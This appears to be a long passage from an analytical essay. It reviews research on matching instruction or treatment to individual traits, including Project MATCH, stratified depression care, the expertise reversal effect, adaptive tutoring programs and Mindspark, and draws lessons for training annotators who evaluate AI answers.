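Pashler and colleagues reviewed the experiments done after Cronbach and Snow's book and found conflicting results. In a 1989 study of children learning fractions, pupils with low scores on a hidden-figures test did better on the hardest problems after a tightly structured lesson, while those with high scores did better after working at their own pace. Two other studies, from 1980 and 1981, found no interaction between general ability and structure. In a 1980 social studies experiment with 146 pupils, the more able pupils did better on multiple-choice questions after conventional lectures, and the less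 able did better after doing their own research or debating public issues, which is roughly the reverse of the prediction. The researchers argued afterwards that the lectures were more demanding because pupils had to take notes and memorise, which shows how loosely "structure" was defined.

Pashler and colleagues were more hopeful about research that starts from a specific mental process. For example, some readers are bad at fitting the parts of a text into a coherent whole. Callender and McDaniel (2007) gave college students a chapter from a psychology textbook, with or without inserted questions to help them organise what they read. The questions helped poor readers only with the points they covered. Good readers gained nothing from the questions and did worse on the rest of the chapter.

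This was one chapter in one laboratory, but the reasoning is much more specific than "weak students need structure". The researchers identified a fault, chose a remedy for it, and predicted who would not need that remedy. If annotators are similar, a lesson on the habit of rewarding long answers might help those who have it, waste the time of those who don't, and do nothing about anyone's other faults.

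Research on second-language teaching also uses fairly narrow aptitudes, such as working memory and skill in analysing how a language works, and it appears to have the best record of finding aptitude-treatment interactions (ATIs). In *Aptitude-treatment interaction studies in second language acquisition*, Vatz, Tare and colleagues reviewed studies of how learners with different cognitive abilities respond to different instruction, and most of those studies showed significant ATIs. This may be because a lesson that explains grammar rules depends heavily on a learner's ability to analyse language, while one built on hearing many examples may depend more on memory.

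But small samples and selective reporting could produce much the same record. The five learning-styles experiments that explicitly recruited learners of English as a foreign or second language had between 13 and 80 participants. If the true ATI is 0.4 standard deviations between the stronger and weaker halves, a study with 60 learners has a standard error of about 0.5 and only a 12% chance of finding a significant result. If researchers had each tested a single interaction of that size and published whatever they found, about one study in eight would have reported a significant result. An estimate would have to reach about one standard deviation, two and a half times the true value, to be significant.

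So either the real interactions are very large, or many researchers had more than one chance to find them. Suppose a study measures three aptitudes and tests learners in four ways. That gives 12 possible interactions, and if none of them is real, the chance that at least one will be significant is still 46%, or somewhat less if the measures overlap. Researchers are more likely to write up a significant result, and journals are more likely to accept it. Under those conditions, one would expect most studies in a collection to report a significant ATI even if no ATI existed.

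This does not prove the language findings false. Vatz and colleagues caution that few studies have used a rigorous design, in which some learners of each type get the teaching that should suit them and others get the teaching that should not. If luck explains the results, the significant interactions should be scattered across different aptitudes and point in different directions. Several studies in which good working memory, for example, always favoured the same kind of lesson would be much harder to attribute to luck, especially if the researchers had named the aptitude, the test and the direction before collecting any data.

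## Matching patients to treatments: Project MATCH and later trials

Project MATCH, a trial of alcohol treatment, met those conditions. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, a US government agency, began it in 1989 to find out whether patients do better when their treatment fits their characteristics. The trial lasted eight years and cost about $27 million. Its researchers specified the patient characteristics, the measures and the expected direction of each effect before they had any results.

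They had reason to be hopeful. Mattson (1994), in *Patient-Treatment Matching*, written at the agency while the trial was running, counted about 30 studies that reported benefits from matching. In one of them, women did better with lectures and films, and men did better with group therapy. But Mattson noted that other researchers had not replicated these studies. In *Comments on Project MATCH* (1999), a collection of responses to the trial, the psychiatrist Colin Drummond pointed out that many of the studies also relied on analyses the researchers had thought of after seeing the data.

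### Three treatments and 33 predictions

The researchers randomly assigned 1,726 patients to three treatments, all of which aimed at abstinence and consisted of one-to-one sessions over 12 weeks. Cognitive-behavioural therapy had 12 sessions and taught patients to cope with situations that led them to drink. Twelve-step facilitation also had 12 sessions and encouraged patients to join Alcoholics Anonymous (AA). Motivational enhancement therapy had only four sessions, in which the therapist avoided confrontation and tried to strengthen the patient's own wish to change.

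Of the patients, 952 were outpatients and 774 were in aftercare, having just finished inpatient or intensive day treatment. The researchers ran the two groups as parallel trials to see whether a match in one group also appeared in the other.

Their predictions were about 21 patient characteristics. The Project MATCH Research Group (1997), in *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity*, tested the ten they trusted most, with 16 predicted contrasts between treatments. Allen, Anton and colleagues, in *Project MATCH secondary a priori hypotheses*, tested the other 11, with 17 contrasts. For example, the researchers expected patients whose friends encouraged drinking to do worse with motivational therapy than with the other two treatments. AA would give these patients sober company, and cognitive-behavioural therapy would teach them to refuse a drink, but motivational therapy would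 do neither.

The two main outcomes were the percentage of days without alcohol and the number of drinks on a drinking day. The researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold among all the tests of a given characteristic, so that each characteristic had at most about a 5% chance of producing a false match in each analysis.

### Four matches, none in both groups

Results from the first year after treatment supported only one of the 16 primary contrasts, and only in part. Outpatients with few psychiatric problems were sober on more days after twelve-step facilitation than after cognitive-behavioural therapy (87% against 73% in the sixth month). The researchers had also expected cognitive-behavioural therapy to be better for patients with severe psychiatric problems, but it was not. Two of the 17 secondary contrasts were also supported. A fourth match appeared only at the three-year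 follow-up, which covered only outpatients.

| Match | Group | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few psychiatric problems: twelve-step better than cognitive-behavioural | Outpatients | Yes | No |
| High anger: motivational better | Outpatients | Yes | Yes |
| High dependence: twelve-step better; low dependence: cognitive-behavioural better | Aftercare | Yes | Not measured |
| Friends who encourage drinking: twelve-step better than motivational | Outpatients | No | Yes |

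Matching effects were inconsistent, as they had been in Porteus's economics and philosophy classes. According to *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment*, less motivated outpatients had about 10% more sober days after motivational therapy than after cognitive-behavioural therapy in the final month of the first-year follow-up. By the third year, that difference had also disappeared.

Matching on anger gave the most consistent result. The Project MATCH Research Group (1998), in *Matching Alcoholism Treatments to Client Heterogeneity*, reported on the 806 outpatients it managed to interview after three years. Among the angriest third, patients given motivational therapy were sober on 76.4% of days, against 66.3% for those given either of the other treatments. Among the least angry third, the effect reversed, with 62.4% for motivational therapy against 73.2% for the others.

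Suppose a clinic has been giving all its patients one of the other two treatments, and now switches the angriest third to motivational therapy. Those patients' share of sober days rises by 10.1 percentage points, so the average over all patients rises by 3.4 points, or about one more sober day a month. That would be worthwhile, since it requires only a questionnaire to identify the angriest patients. But the estimate is probably too high, because anger stood out among 21 characteristics, and the largest of many estimated effects is usually partly due to luck.

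Matching patients by how much their friends support drinking appears to have a larger effect but is less useful. Among patients with the most support for drinking, those given twelve-step facilitation were sober on 76.9% of days, compared with 60.6% for those given motivational therapy. Among patients with the least support, motivational therapy was ahead by only 3.8 percentage points. If a clinic gave everyone twelve-step facilitation, the third of patients with the least support would lose 3.8 points, which is less than half a sober day a month when averaged across all patients.

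Two of the 21 characteristics passed the test at three years, when about one would be expected to pass by chance even if no match were real. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the anger match, which had a p-value of 0.0005. But its return in the third year was not a replication, because the patients were the same. The match did not appear in the aftercare group, which could have provided a replication.

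Several patient characteristics were much better at predicting who would recover than at showing which treatment to use. Readiness to change, whichever treatment the patient received, accounted for 3.9% of the variation in sober days, three times as much as the anger match. Mattson had warned against confusing the two kinds of characteristic, and Cronbach had given a similar warning about "valid but useless" tests.

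### How much the negative result can bear

Small trials usually miss interactions between patient characteristics and treatments, but Project MATCH was large enough to detect some that explained only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. By a rough calculation, an interaction that explained 2% would have had about a 95% chance of reaching significance among the outpatients at three years. There could still be many tiny interactions, but a large one for any of the 21 characteristics seems unlikely.

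Some critics objected that no patient in the trial had been matched to a treatment. The trial's researchers replied in *Comments on Project MATCH* that random assignment matches some patients and mismatches others by chance, since each patient is equally likely to get the "right" or the "wrong" treatment. Random assignment also let them test for matches on any other characteristic they had measured. They searched for matches they had failed to predict, without adjusting for chance findings, and found none.

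They had also written down the steps by which each match was supposed to work. When a predicted match did not appear, the steps had failed too. They could trace the steps for the matches on dependence and drinking friends, where twelve-step patients went to more AA meetings and those who went drank less. They could not do so for psychiatric problems or anger, so their most consistent match has no confirmed explanation.

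The count of failures exaggerates how badly the theory did. The psychologist John Finney noticed that some of the predictions contradicted each other, so at least one had to fail. One implied that cognitive-behavioural therapy would work better than motivational therapy for patients with severe psychiatric problems and equally well for the rest, making it better on average. Another implied that motivational therapy would work better for patients who were not ready to change and equally well for the rest, making motivational therapy better on average.

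### Too alike, too good, or aimed at the wrong traits

Matching patients to treatments could not improve outcomes if the three treatments worked in much the same way. Drummond observed that they were similar in intensity, duration, setting and delivery. Ashton (1999), in *Project MATCH*, added that the treatments did not have the separate effects their theories implied. For instance, cognitive-behavioural therapy did not especially improve social skills, and motivational therapy, despite its gentler style, did not especially strengthen the bond between patient and therapist.

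The three therapies did differ in practice, though. Reviewers of the session videotapes could easily tell them apart, and twelve-step patients attended more than six AA meetings a month, against about two for motivational patients and one for cognitive-behavioural patients. The objection limits the conclusion to talking therapies like these, and matching patients to drugs or family therapy might produce larger benefits. But it gives a developer little reason to expect tailored training to work, since two short courses on judging AI answers would probably differ less than these therapies did.

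Another objection is that everyone improved so much that matching could not have helped further. Patients went from about 25 drinking days a month to fewer than six, and from 15 drinks on a drinking day to three. The trial had no untreated group, so nobody knows how much of this improvement the treatment caused. Most of it came in the first week, and people often seek help when their drinking is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway.

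But many outpatients still had room to improve. After three years, about 29% were completely abstinent, and the rest drank on 44% of days on average. Ashton also pointed out that if a therapy irritates a patient, delivering it more faithfully should make the mismatch worse.

A better version of this objection is that the attention patients received from researchers may have helped all of them and so hidden any matches between patients and treatments. Patients had eight hours of assessment before treatment and five follow-up interviews in the first year after it. One could remember the name of her follow-up researcher but not her therapist's. The psychologist Nick Heather saw some force in this objection, but concluded that any matches hidden this way could not have been very substantial.

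The researchers may also have measured the wrong things. Ashton suggested that recovery depends less on fixed traits than on a patient's relationships and circumstances, which change. The researchers also randomised only 39% of the people they screened, and the exclusions removed many of the most disturbed patients, for whom psychiatric severity might have mattered more. Therapists who adapt treatment to a patient may consider a dozen traits together, rather than one at a time, along with what the patient wants. Heather stressed that the trial did not test this skill.

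The trial's results show that matching patients on one trait at a time can produce conflicting recommendations. If a patient is angry and has friends who all drink, the anger match recommends motivational therapy, while the match based on friends' drinking recommends twelve-step facilitation. A rule that weighs both traits would at least give a single recommendation.

### Assigning patients by a prediction from many variables

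Researchers can build such a rule from the records of past patients. They fit one model that predicts how a patient with characteristics x will do under treatment A, and another for treatment B. The predicted advantage of A for that patient is

D(x) = predicted outcome under A − predicted outcome under B

and the rule recommends A whenever D(x) is positive. Many small matches can add up this way. If anger favours motivational therapy by 4 points and drinking friends favour twelve-step facilitation by 9, the rule recommends twelve-step facilitation by 5. The errors add up as well, and a model with dozens of variables will pick up patterns that exist only by luck in the patients used to build it. Researchers therefore have to test it on other patients.

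In 2020, Schwartz and colleagues used data from 1,379 patients to build and test a rule for choosing between cognitive-behavioural and psychodynamic therapy. Among the patients set aside for testing, those who received the recommended therapy did not do significantly better than those who received the other, according to a summary in *Digital and AI-Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*. But among the half with the largest predicted advantage, symptoms fell by 53% with the recommended therapy and by 38% with the other, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. This suggests following the rule only when it predicts a large advantage, and otherwise choosing by cost or the patient's preference.

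A simpler rule predicts only who is likely to do badly, and gives those people more intensive treatment. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested such a rule in England's public talking-therapy services, which normally use stepped care. Most patients there begin with up to eight half-hour sessions of guided self-help or similar treatment, and move on to as many as 20 hour-long therapy sessions if they are still ill. In stratified care, a computer program used each patient's depression, anxiety, daily functioning, personality traits, employment and ethnicity to predict their chance of recovery. It recommended that patients with poor prospects skip the first step.

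The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients between them, to one system or the other. They counted patients as recovered if their score on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by at least six points and ended below ten.

| | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from depression | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Recovered, poor predicted prospects | 39.4% | 33.8% |
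| Recovered, better predicted prospects | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Received intensive therapy at some point | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Average number of sessions | 7.1 | 5.8 |

Stratified care raised the odds of recovery by 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 87%. It made no significant difference to anxiety. It cost about £105 more per patient, or roughly £1,320 for each additional patient who improved. The clinicians knew which system they were using, which could have affected whom they recruited. But the patients in stratified care were more depressed at the start, so any such bias may have worked against it.

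### More care or different care

Only patients with better prospects improved significantly more under stratified care. Delgadillo and colleagues had expected the benefit to come from patients with poor prospects, who would get intensive therapy sooner. Few patients had poor prospects, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the result still does not support the reasoning behind the rule.

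The researchers offered another possible explanation, which was that stratified care simply gave more people intensive therapy. Two effects need separating here, and a short formula does it:

average recovery = L + h·B + C

L is the recovery rate if everyone gets the light treatment, h is the share of patients who get the intensive treatment, and B is the intensive treatment's average advantage over the light one. C is the covariance between getting the intensive treatment and benefiting from it. It is zero if a service assigns the intensive treatment by lottery, and positive only if the patients who get it benefit more than average. C therefore measures the gain from choosing the right patients.

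Stratified care raised h by about 28 percentage points and recovery by about 7. If C played no part, intensive therapy would need a large average advantage, 26 points, to produce that gain. But the gain is uncertain and could be anywhere from about zero to 14 points. An average advantage of 10 points would add nearly 3 points to recovery without any skill in choosing patients, which also fits the data.

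In the stratified group, at least 126 of the 423 patients with better prospects also went straight to intensive therapy, since 286 patients started with it and the program had classed only 160 as having poor prospects. Some of them did so because national guidelines require intensive therapy for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. A trial could settle the matter by adding a third group with as many intensive places as the stratified group, assigned at random among the patients eligible for either treatment.

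The program predicted who would do badly, not who would gain most from extra help. In Project MATCH, the researchers had predicted that patients with more severe alcohol problems would need more than four sessions, but they found no such relationship in the year after treatment. Similarly, an annotator's low accuracy score predicts poor work, but it doesn't show how much that annotator would gain from targeted training.

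Pooled results don't separate the same two effects either. Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023), in *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*, reviewed 17 randomised trials with 7,617 participants. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* reports that personalised treatment beat standard treatment by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and that eight of 14 comparisons favoured it. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen patient from the personalised groups would do better than one from the standard groups about 56% of the time. The review's much larger figure of 0.89 comes from comparisons with people who received no active treatment, so it mostly shows that therapy works.

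Personalising content alone has a weaker record. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs*, which covers internet-based treatments, found six studies that personalised content, usually by choosing modules to suit a patient's symptoms. Only one found it better than standard content, and patients in that study also chose the frequency and form of their guidance.

Stepped care removes much of the need for prediction, because clinicians offer more intensive treatment only to patients who don't respond to the first one. Drummond recommended studying it after Project MATCH, and earlier reviews cited by Delgadillo and colleagues found that it beats usual care for depression by about a third of a standard deviation. A developer could do something similar by giving every annotator a short course, testing them again, and offering a longer course only to those who still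 judge badly. The second test would also spare the longer course for some annotators who were just unlucky on the first test.

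## Adjusting instruction to what learners already know

In stepped care, clinicians see how a patient responds before deciding what to offer next. Teachers can similarly check what a learner can do, adjust their help, and check again. This tailoring has a much better record than matching lessons to personality or learning style.

### Help that becomes a hindrance

Slava Kalyuga, an educational psychologist, and two colleagues taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees studied diagrams with explanations written into them, and others studied the diagrams alone. At first, the explanations raised scores on a fault-finding test by 1.9 standard deviations. The researchers then gave everyone the same intensive training and repeated the comparison. By the end, trainees who saw only the diagrams did better by 0.9 standard deviations and found the material easier to process.

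Help that novices need can hold back people who already know the material. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. "Expertise" here means only fluency in one class of task, so even a small child can be an expert at folding paper. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviewed experiments with more than 2,200 students. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations. A positive number means learners did better with more help.

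| Task | More help | Less help | Novices | Advanced learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in wiring diagrams | Diagram with text | Diagram alone | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples | Problems to solve | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| Using a database program | Worked examples | Free exploration | +0.91 | −0.31 |
| Reading a bus timetable (complex material) | Studying the instructions | Imagining the steps | +0.71 | −0.80 |
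| Learning how a pump works | Text with simulation | Text alone | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| Zoology and ecology | Text with overviews | Text alone | +1.17 | +0.38 |

In the pump and zoology experiments, the help never became harmful. Some of the negative figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The geometry experiment had only 21 advanced learners, so the standard error is about 0.44, which is larger than the difference. Kalyuga reports that full reversals are less common than partial ones, in which the method makes a clear difference to only one of the two groups. Only a full reversal would give a developer a reason, beyond saving time, to keep strong evaluators out of a course.

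The aptitude in these experiments is prior knowledge, which, unlike anxiety or conformity, researchers can change. They can train one group of people and watch the best teaching method for that group change. In the timetable experiment, the same primary school children were novices at the start and advanced learners two weeks later, so any rule that sorted them only once, at the start, would have been wrong by then.

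### The working-memory account

The usual explanation starts with working memory, which holds whatever people are thinking about but only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Long-term memory has no such limit, and knowledge stored there lets people treat many items as one. A beginner sees 5(x − 2) = 20 as separate symbols and operations, while someone who has solved fifty such equations sees one familiar pattern.

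A beginner solving that equation without help has to keep in mind the equation, the aim of getting x alone, and several possible moves, such as multiplying out the bracket or adding 2 to both sides. Not knowing which move is likely to work, they try one after another. This search takes up the capacity they need to notice what kind of equation it is and why the successful move worked, so they may find the answer and still learn little.

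A worked example removes the need to search for a solution by showing every step: divide both sides by 5 to get x − 2 = 4, then add 2 to both sides to get x = 6. The beginner can then focus on why each step follows.

An advanced learner can write down x = 6 at once. If the lesson makes them study the printed steps, they have to compare each step with the method they already use, which takes effort and teaches them nothing. They would learn more by solving a harder equation themselves, such as 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8.

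Between these two stages, a teacher can fade the guidance. The first example shows every step, the next leaves the last step to the learner, the one after leaves the last two, and so on until the learner is solving whole problems. In a 2005 doctoral dissertation that Kalyuga describes, Reisslein tested how fast to fade guidance for engineering students learning to analyse electrical circuits. One group lost a printed step with every example, another lost a step with every second example, and a third went straight to solving problems. Slow fading worked best for students who knew little and worst for those who knew more.

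The size of the differences doesn't fit the theory so well. Among students who knew little, slow fading beat fast fading by 1.3 standard deviations but beat having no faded examples by only 0.5. If novices need guidance, leaving it out entirely should have hurt them more than removing it quickly. The most likely reason is noise, since each comparison involved fewer than 40 of these students.

### Doubts about the explanation

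If worked examples help by sparing working memory, they should most help people with the least working memory. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* (Bichler, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 115 university students who practised on six statistics problems. Each problem described an imaginary researcher's question, mixing relevant and irrelevant details, and asked how to analyse it. Half the students, chosen at random, saw worked solutions. The benefit did not depend significantly on working-memory capacity, and an earlier, similar study had not found the expected pattern either.

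Working memory capacity did matter in one respect, because worked examples led students with less of it to write better justifications of their answers, and better justifications were associated with larger gains. Students who were slow to switch between mental tasks also gained more from the examples, as they had in the earlier study. Examples may save people from switching back and forth between a problem and the theory, and this may matter more than how many items they can hold in mind.

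Another possible explanation is motivation. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, points out that close guidance can make a novice feel competent and an expert feel constrained. If experts do worse because they can't help reading the explanations in a course, the course should remove them, but if the problem is that experts resent being led, it might be enough to put the explanations behind a button and let people decide whether to read them.

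### How large the effect is

The same article reports the main results of a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with a lot did 0.428 standard deviations better with less. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

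This is the pattern that Cronbach hoped for and that researchers on learning styles rarely found. Suppose half of a pool are novices and half are advanced. Giving everyone a lot of support instead of a little raises the average by only 0.04 standard deviations, because the novices' gain and the advanced learners' loss nearly cancel out. Giving novices a lot of support and advanced learners a little raises the average by 0.25 compared with little support for everyone, and by 0.21 compared with a lot of support for everyone. But if the test misplaces a quarter of each group, the advantage over a lot of support for everyone falls to about 0.10. Real pools also include many people in the middle, for whom the choice matters less.

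As with the language studies, selective publication could have inflated the averages. A rough check is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and the evidence from the experiments in Kalyuga's review is mixed. Across all the comparisons, the median gap between the effect on novices and the effect on advanced learners is about 1.1 standard deviations. Of the five studies that compared more than 100 learners, three found gaps of 0.5 to 0.7, and the other two found gaps of 1.9 and 3.0, which are among the largest of all. The gap in the 2025 meta-analysis is 0.93, a little smaller than in the earlier studies, as one would expect if their results were somewhat inflated. Even so, the effect has held up much better than most aptitude-treatment interactions.

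### Law, statistics and other tasks without a fixed method

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a definite procedure, such as solving equations or analysing circuits. Choosing the better of two answers about tax law has no such procedure, and two competent people may weigh the same faults differently.

Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013), in *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, taught novice and advanced law students to reason about legal cases. The advanced students knew significantly more at the start, but worked examples were better than practice problems for both groups. The researchers had suspected this, because less structured tasks take longer to master, so examples may stay useful for longer. According to *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, research on clinical cases has also found that examples help both novice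 and advanced learners.

The statistics problems that Bichler and colleagues used were also loosely structured, and the advantage of examples did shrink as students' prior knowledge rose. Apart from any benefit that came through better written justifications, students who knew little at the start gained about 1.4 points on a 26-point test from studying examples. Students who knew a lot lost an estimated 0.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 0.8. So examples did not noticeably help the students who knew a lot, but there is no good evidence that they did harm.

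The safest starting point is to give all annotators, including the skilled ones, worked examples of difficult judgements. An example might take two answers about a tax rule, list the factual claims in each, show how to check them, and explain why a small error about a deadline outweighs a clearer layout. Expertise reversal seems more likely in mechanical tasks, such as applying a formatting rule or checking arithmetic, so experienced annotators could probably skip the lessons on those.

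The weakest learners can also know too little to benefit from the help they are given. In a 2003 experiment included in Kalyuga's review, Tina Seufert gave students hints on how a scientific text related to its pictures. Students with moderate knowledge of the subject understood much more with the hints. Students who knew least did not, because they lacked the basic concepts that the hints relied on. Kalyuga treats the middle group as the novices and leaves the lowest group out of the table. This is a defensible way to test the theory, but it excludes the people whom targeted training would pick first. The experiment resembles the threshold model of debate, in which extra help is most useful to people just below the level at which they can use it. Testing evaluators and giving all the weak ones the same short course could easily miss those who first need a more basic course.

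### Programs that choose the next task

To act on the reversal effect, a teacher has to know how much each learner currently knows, and ordinary tests are too slow to repeat every few minutes. So Kalyuga and Sweller developed a quick test that briefly shows the learner a problem and asks only for the first step they would take. Given 5(x − 2) = 20, a learner who writes 5x − 10 = 20 is still working through the procedure, while one who writes x = 6 has absorbed it. In several areas of school mathematics, scores on such tests correlated with scores on conventional ones at up to 0.92, and the quick tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

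Kalyuga and Sweller then built the quick test into a computer tutorial on equations for high school students. An initial test determined how many worked steps each student saw. The program tested students again after each stage. Those who passed moved on to a stage with fewer worked steps, and those who failed repeated the stage. Students taught this way improved by 0.46 standard deviations more than a control group. In a second experiment, the program also accounted for how hard students found the tasks, and the advantage was 0.55.

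The control groups make these experiments unusually informative. Some control students worked through the tasks that the program had chosen for a partner in the adaptive group, and others worked through the whole set. Both kinds of control student had about as much teaching as the adaptive group, or more, so extra time cannot explain the result. Copying a partner's tasks also separates the effect of the lessons themselves from the effect of fitting them to the student, which the English depression trial did not separate. Both partners get the same lessons, but the program chose them to suit only one, so the difference between their results measures the value of choosing well.

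Later experiments support the idea with some qualifications. In a tutorial on motion problems in physics, adaptive teaching took less time and effort than the standard version, but it made no difference which of two rules the program used to adapt. In a 2006 experiment, Salden and colleagues found that personalised task selection beat a fixed sequence by 0.58 standard deviations, and that letting learners choose tasks by preference worked about as well as letting the program choose.

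That last result is surprising, because Peterson's pupils had preferred the classes in which they learned least. Kalyuga interprets the wider research as showing that giving learners control over their lessons has more often hurt learning than helped it, and that people need to know a subject fairly well before they can choose sensibly. But in a pilot study on dietetics, learners scored 0.25 standard deviations higher when they chose from a few suitable tasks picked by the program than when the program made the whole decision. A developer could similarly let annotators pick which kind of error to practise on next, from a shortlist based on their recent mistakes.

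All of these were short courses on narrow topics, and some of the researchers who tested the tutorials had also built them and proposed the theory. It is harder to say whether a whole school can teach this way for a year.

### Turning a child's test scores into minutes

Carol Connor, a reading researcher, spent two decades on that question. Her team began by watching lessons and sorting what they saw in two ways. A lesson could concentrate on the code, meaning how letters stand for sounds, or on the meaning of a text. And either the teacher or the child could be managing the child's attention. That gives four kinds of teaching:

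| | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher manages** | The teacher explains phonics to a small group | The teacher reads aloud and leads a discussion |
| **Child manages** | Children practise blending sounds together | A child reads a book of their choice |

Much of the children's progress in reading depended on how much of each kind of teaching they got, and the best mixture differed from child to child. Connor and her colleagues used these observations to write a program called Assessment-to-Instruction, or A2i. *Evaluation of an Expansion Strategy for the Assessment-to-Instruction Professional Support System* (Zhu, Alterman and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each child takes short computer tests of vocabulary and of the ability to connect spoken and written words. The program uses the scores to calculate how many minutes of each kind of teaching the child needs. It then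 suggests which children to teach together and lists suitable activities from the school's reading course.

A much simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a score can become a number of minutes. Suppose A is a child's reading score in autumn, M is the number of minutes of phonics a day, and past classes suggest that

spring score = 20 + A + M × (1 − 0.01A)

A child who already reads well gains less from each minute of instruction. If the teacher wants every child to reach 75 by spring, a child who starts at 40 needs 25 minutes a day, and one who starts at 50 needs 10.

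Most of that difference would exist without an aptitude-treatment interaction. If a minute of phonics raised every child's score by half a point, the first child would still need 30 minutes and the second 10, because the first has further to go. Connor's method can therefore be useful even where the interaction is small. The school day is also a fixed length, so phonics lessons for a child who has mastered phonics, even if harmless in themselves, take time the child could better spend on something else, such as reading a book.

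The children took the tests several times a year, and the program revised its recommendations as their scores changed. One trial also planned to test the children on language, literacy and self-control three times a year, and to film their literacy lessons just as often, according to its grant record at IES, the US government's education research institute.

### What Connor's trials found

In one trial in ten schools, researchers recorded the teaching that 461 first-graders in 47 classrooms received and compared it with the minutes the program recommended. Teachers who used the program came closer to its recommendations than the comparison teachers did, and children whose teaching came closest made the most progress. In a second trial, with 396 first-graders and 25 teachers, children in the individualised classes learned significantly more, and a closer match to the recommendations again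 predicted more progress.

Nobody assigned precision at random, so its link with progress is weaker evidence for the program's calculations than it seems. A teacher who can give each of twenty children the right number of minutes of four kinds of teaching is probably well organised in general, and that may be why the children made more progress.

The longest trial, *A Longitudinal Cluster-Randomized Controlled Study on the Accumulating Effects of Individualized Literacy Instruction*, followed children from first to third grade, more than 45% of them from families living in poverty. Each year the researchers randomly assigned the children's teachers either to individualise reading instruction or to join a similar programme focused on mathematics. Children who had individualised reading instruction in all three years ended up with the strongest reading skills. Across this research, the advantage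 has been about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations per school year, and it built up to about 0.7, a large effect for education research, by the end of third grade.

The mathematics programme was a sensible comparison because it also gave teachers training and attention. But the reading teachers learned more about teaching reading, and they taught it in small groups. Either difference could raise reading scores even if the program's recommendations were useless. Extra reading time could too, if teachers in the mathematics group moved some of their reading time to mathematics. To isolate the effect of the recommendations, a researcher could borrow the design of the equation tutorials and have some teachers unknowingly give each child the minutes calculated for a different child, keeping total time and group size the same.

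### When teachers did not carry it out

The successful trials supported teachers with an initial half-day workshop, monthly meetings, and a visit to their reading lessons every two weeks. *An Evaluation of a Scale-Up Strategy*, by the US research organisation MDRC, puts the cost of the program at about $150 per student per year, more than many schools can afford. MDRC evaluated an attempt to spread the program more cheaply.

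Zhu and colleagues report the results of that evaluation. The researchers randomly assigned 59 schools in 20 districts to two ways of training teachers to use the program. In 29 schools, coaches did all the training in person, and six classroom visits were planned for each teacher in the first year. In the other 30, the group meetings took place by video, and only two classroom visits were planned. Even the fully in-person version offered much less coaching than the original trials.

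Before the pandemic closed the schools, teachers in both groups made only partial use of the program and had difficulty adapting their lessons to its recommendations. They used it even less after the closures. Final reading scores were about the same in both groups, and the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, confirmed in December 2025 that none of the differences was significant.

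Both groups of schools had the program, so this result doesn't show that individualised reading fails in ordinary schools. The researchers had planned to compare them with similar schools that taught in the usual way, but the pandemic disrupted the state tests they needed. The trial shows how much work the method requires of teachers. A program can work out in seconds that one child needs 25 minutes of phonics and another needs 10, but the teacher still has to prepare several lessons at once and keep the rest of the class busy while teaching one group.

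Annotator training could have the same problem. If a program diagnoses each person's errors but a supervisor has to turn the diagnosis into individual coaching, little tailoring may happen in practice. It would be safer for the program to deliver the lesson itself.

### Mindspark and teaching at the child's own level

Many Indian pupils are several years behind the syllabus for their grade, and a lesson pitched at the syllabus can be useless to them. An approach called Teaching at the Right Level addresses this by grouping children by what they can currently do rather than by age or grade. Mindspark, a computer program used in India, applies the same principle to each child separately. It finds the child's level in a subject and delivers lessons from there. Chicago Policy Review's *Digital Tutoring Could Deliver a Tailored Education for Every Child* suggests that software could bring Teaching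 at the Right Level to more of the school system without adding to teachers' work.

In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested Mindspark in an after-school programme for middle-school pupils. The trial included 619 students in Delhi, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. A lottery decided who could attend for free. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the students who lost the lottery.

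Not all the winners attended regularly. The researchers estimated that 90 days of attendance would raise scores by 0.6 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.39 in Hindi. If the benefit is proportional to the number of days attended, the winners averaged about 55 days, including those who never came.

The trial also tested whether weak students gained more. Muralidharan and colleagues found similar absolute gains for all students, but much greater relative gains for the weaker ones, because the weaker students who lost the lottery had learned almost nothing over the period. Suppose that without the programme a strong student improves by 0.30 standard deviations and a weak one by 0.05, and that the programme adds 0.37 to each. The same gain slightly more than doubles the strong student's progress and makes the weak student's more than eight times what it would have been.

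In the equation for aptitude-treatment interactions, b3 is about zero, so the trial does not support the claim that weak learners benefit more from the same training. If places had been scarce, giving them all to the weakest students would have raised the average no more than assigning them by lottery. A school might still prefer the weakest students for fairness, but that reason does not apply to a developer who wants the best data.

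However, a well-tailored course would ideally help weak and strong evaluators about equally, so similar gains aren't evidence that the tailoring failed. An ordinary course suits people at one level and tends to leave behind those below it or bore those above it. When a course adjusts to each learner, there is less reason for one group to gain more than another.

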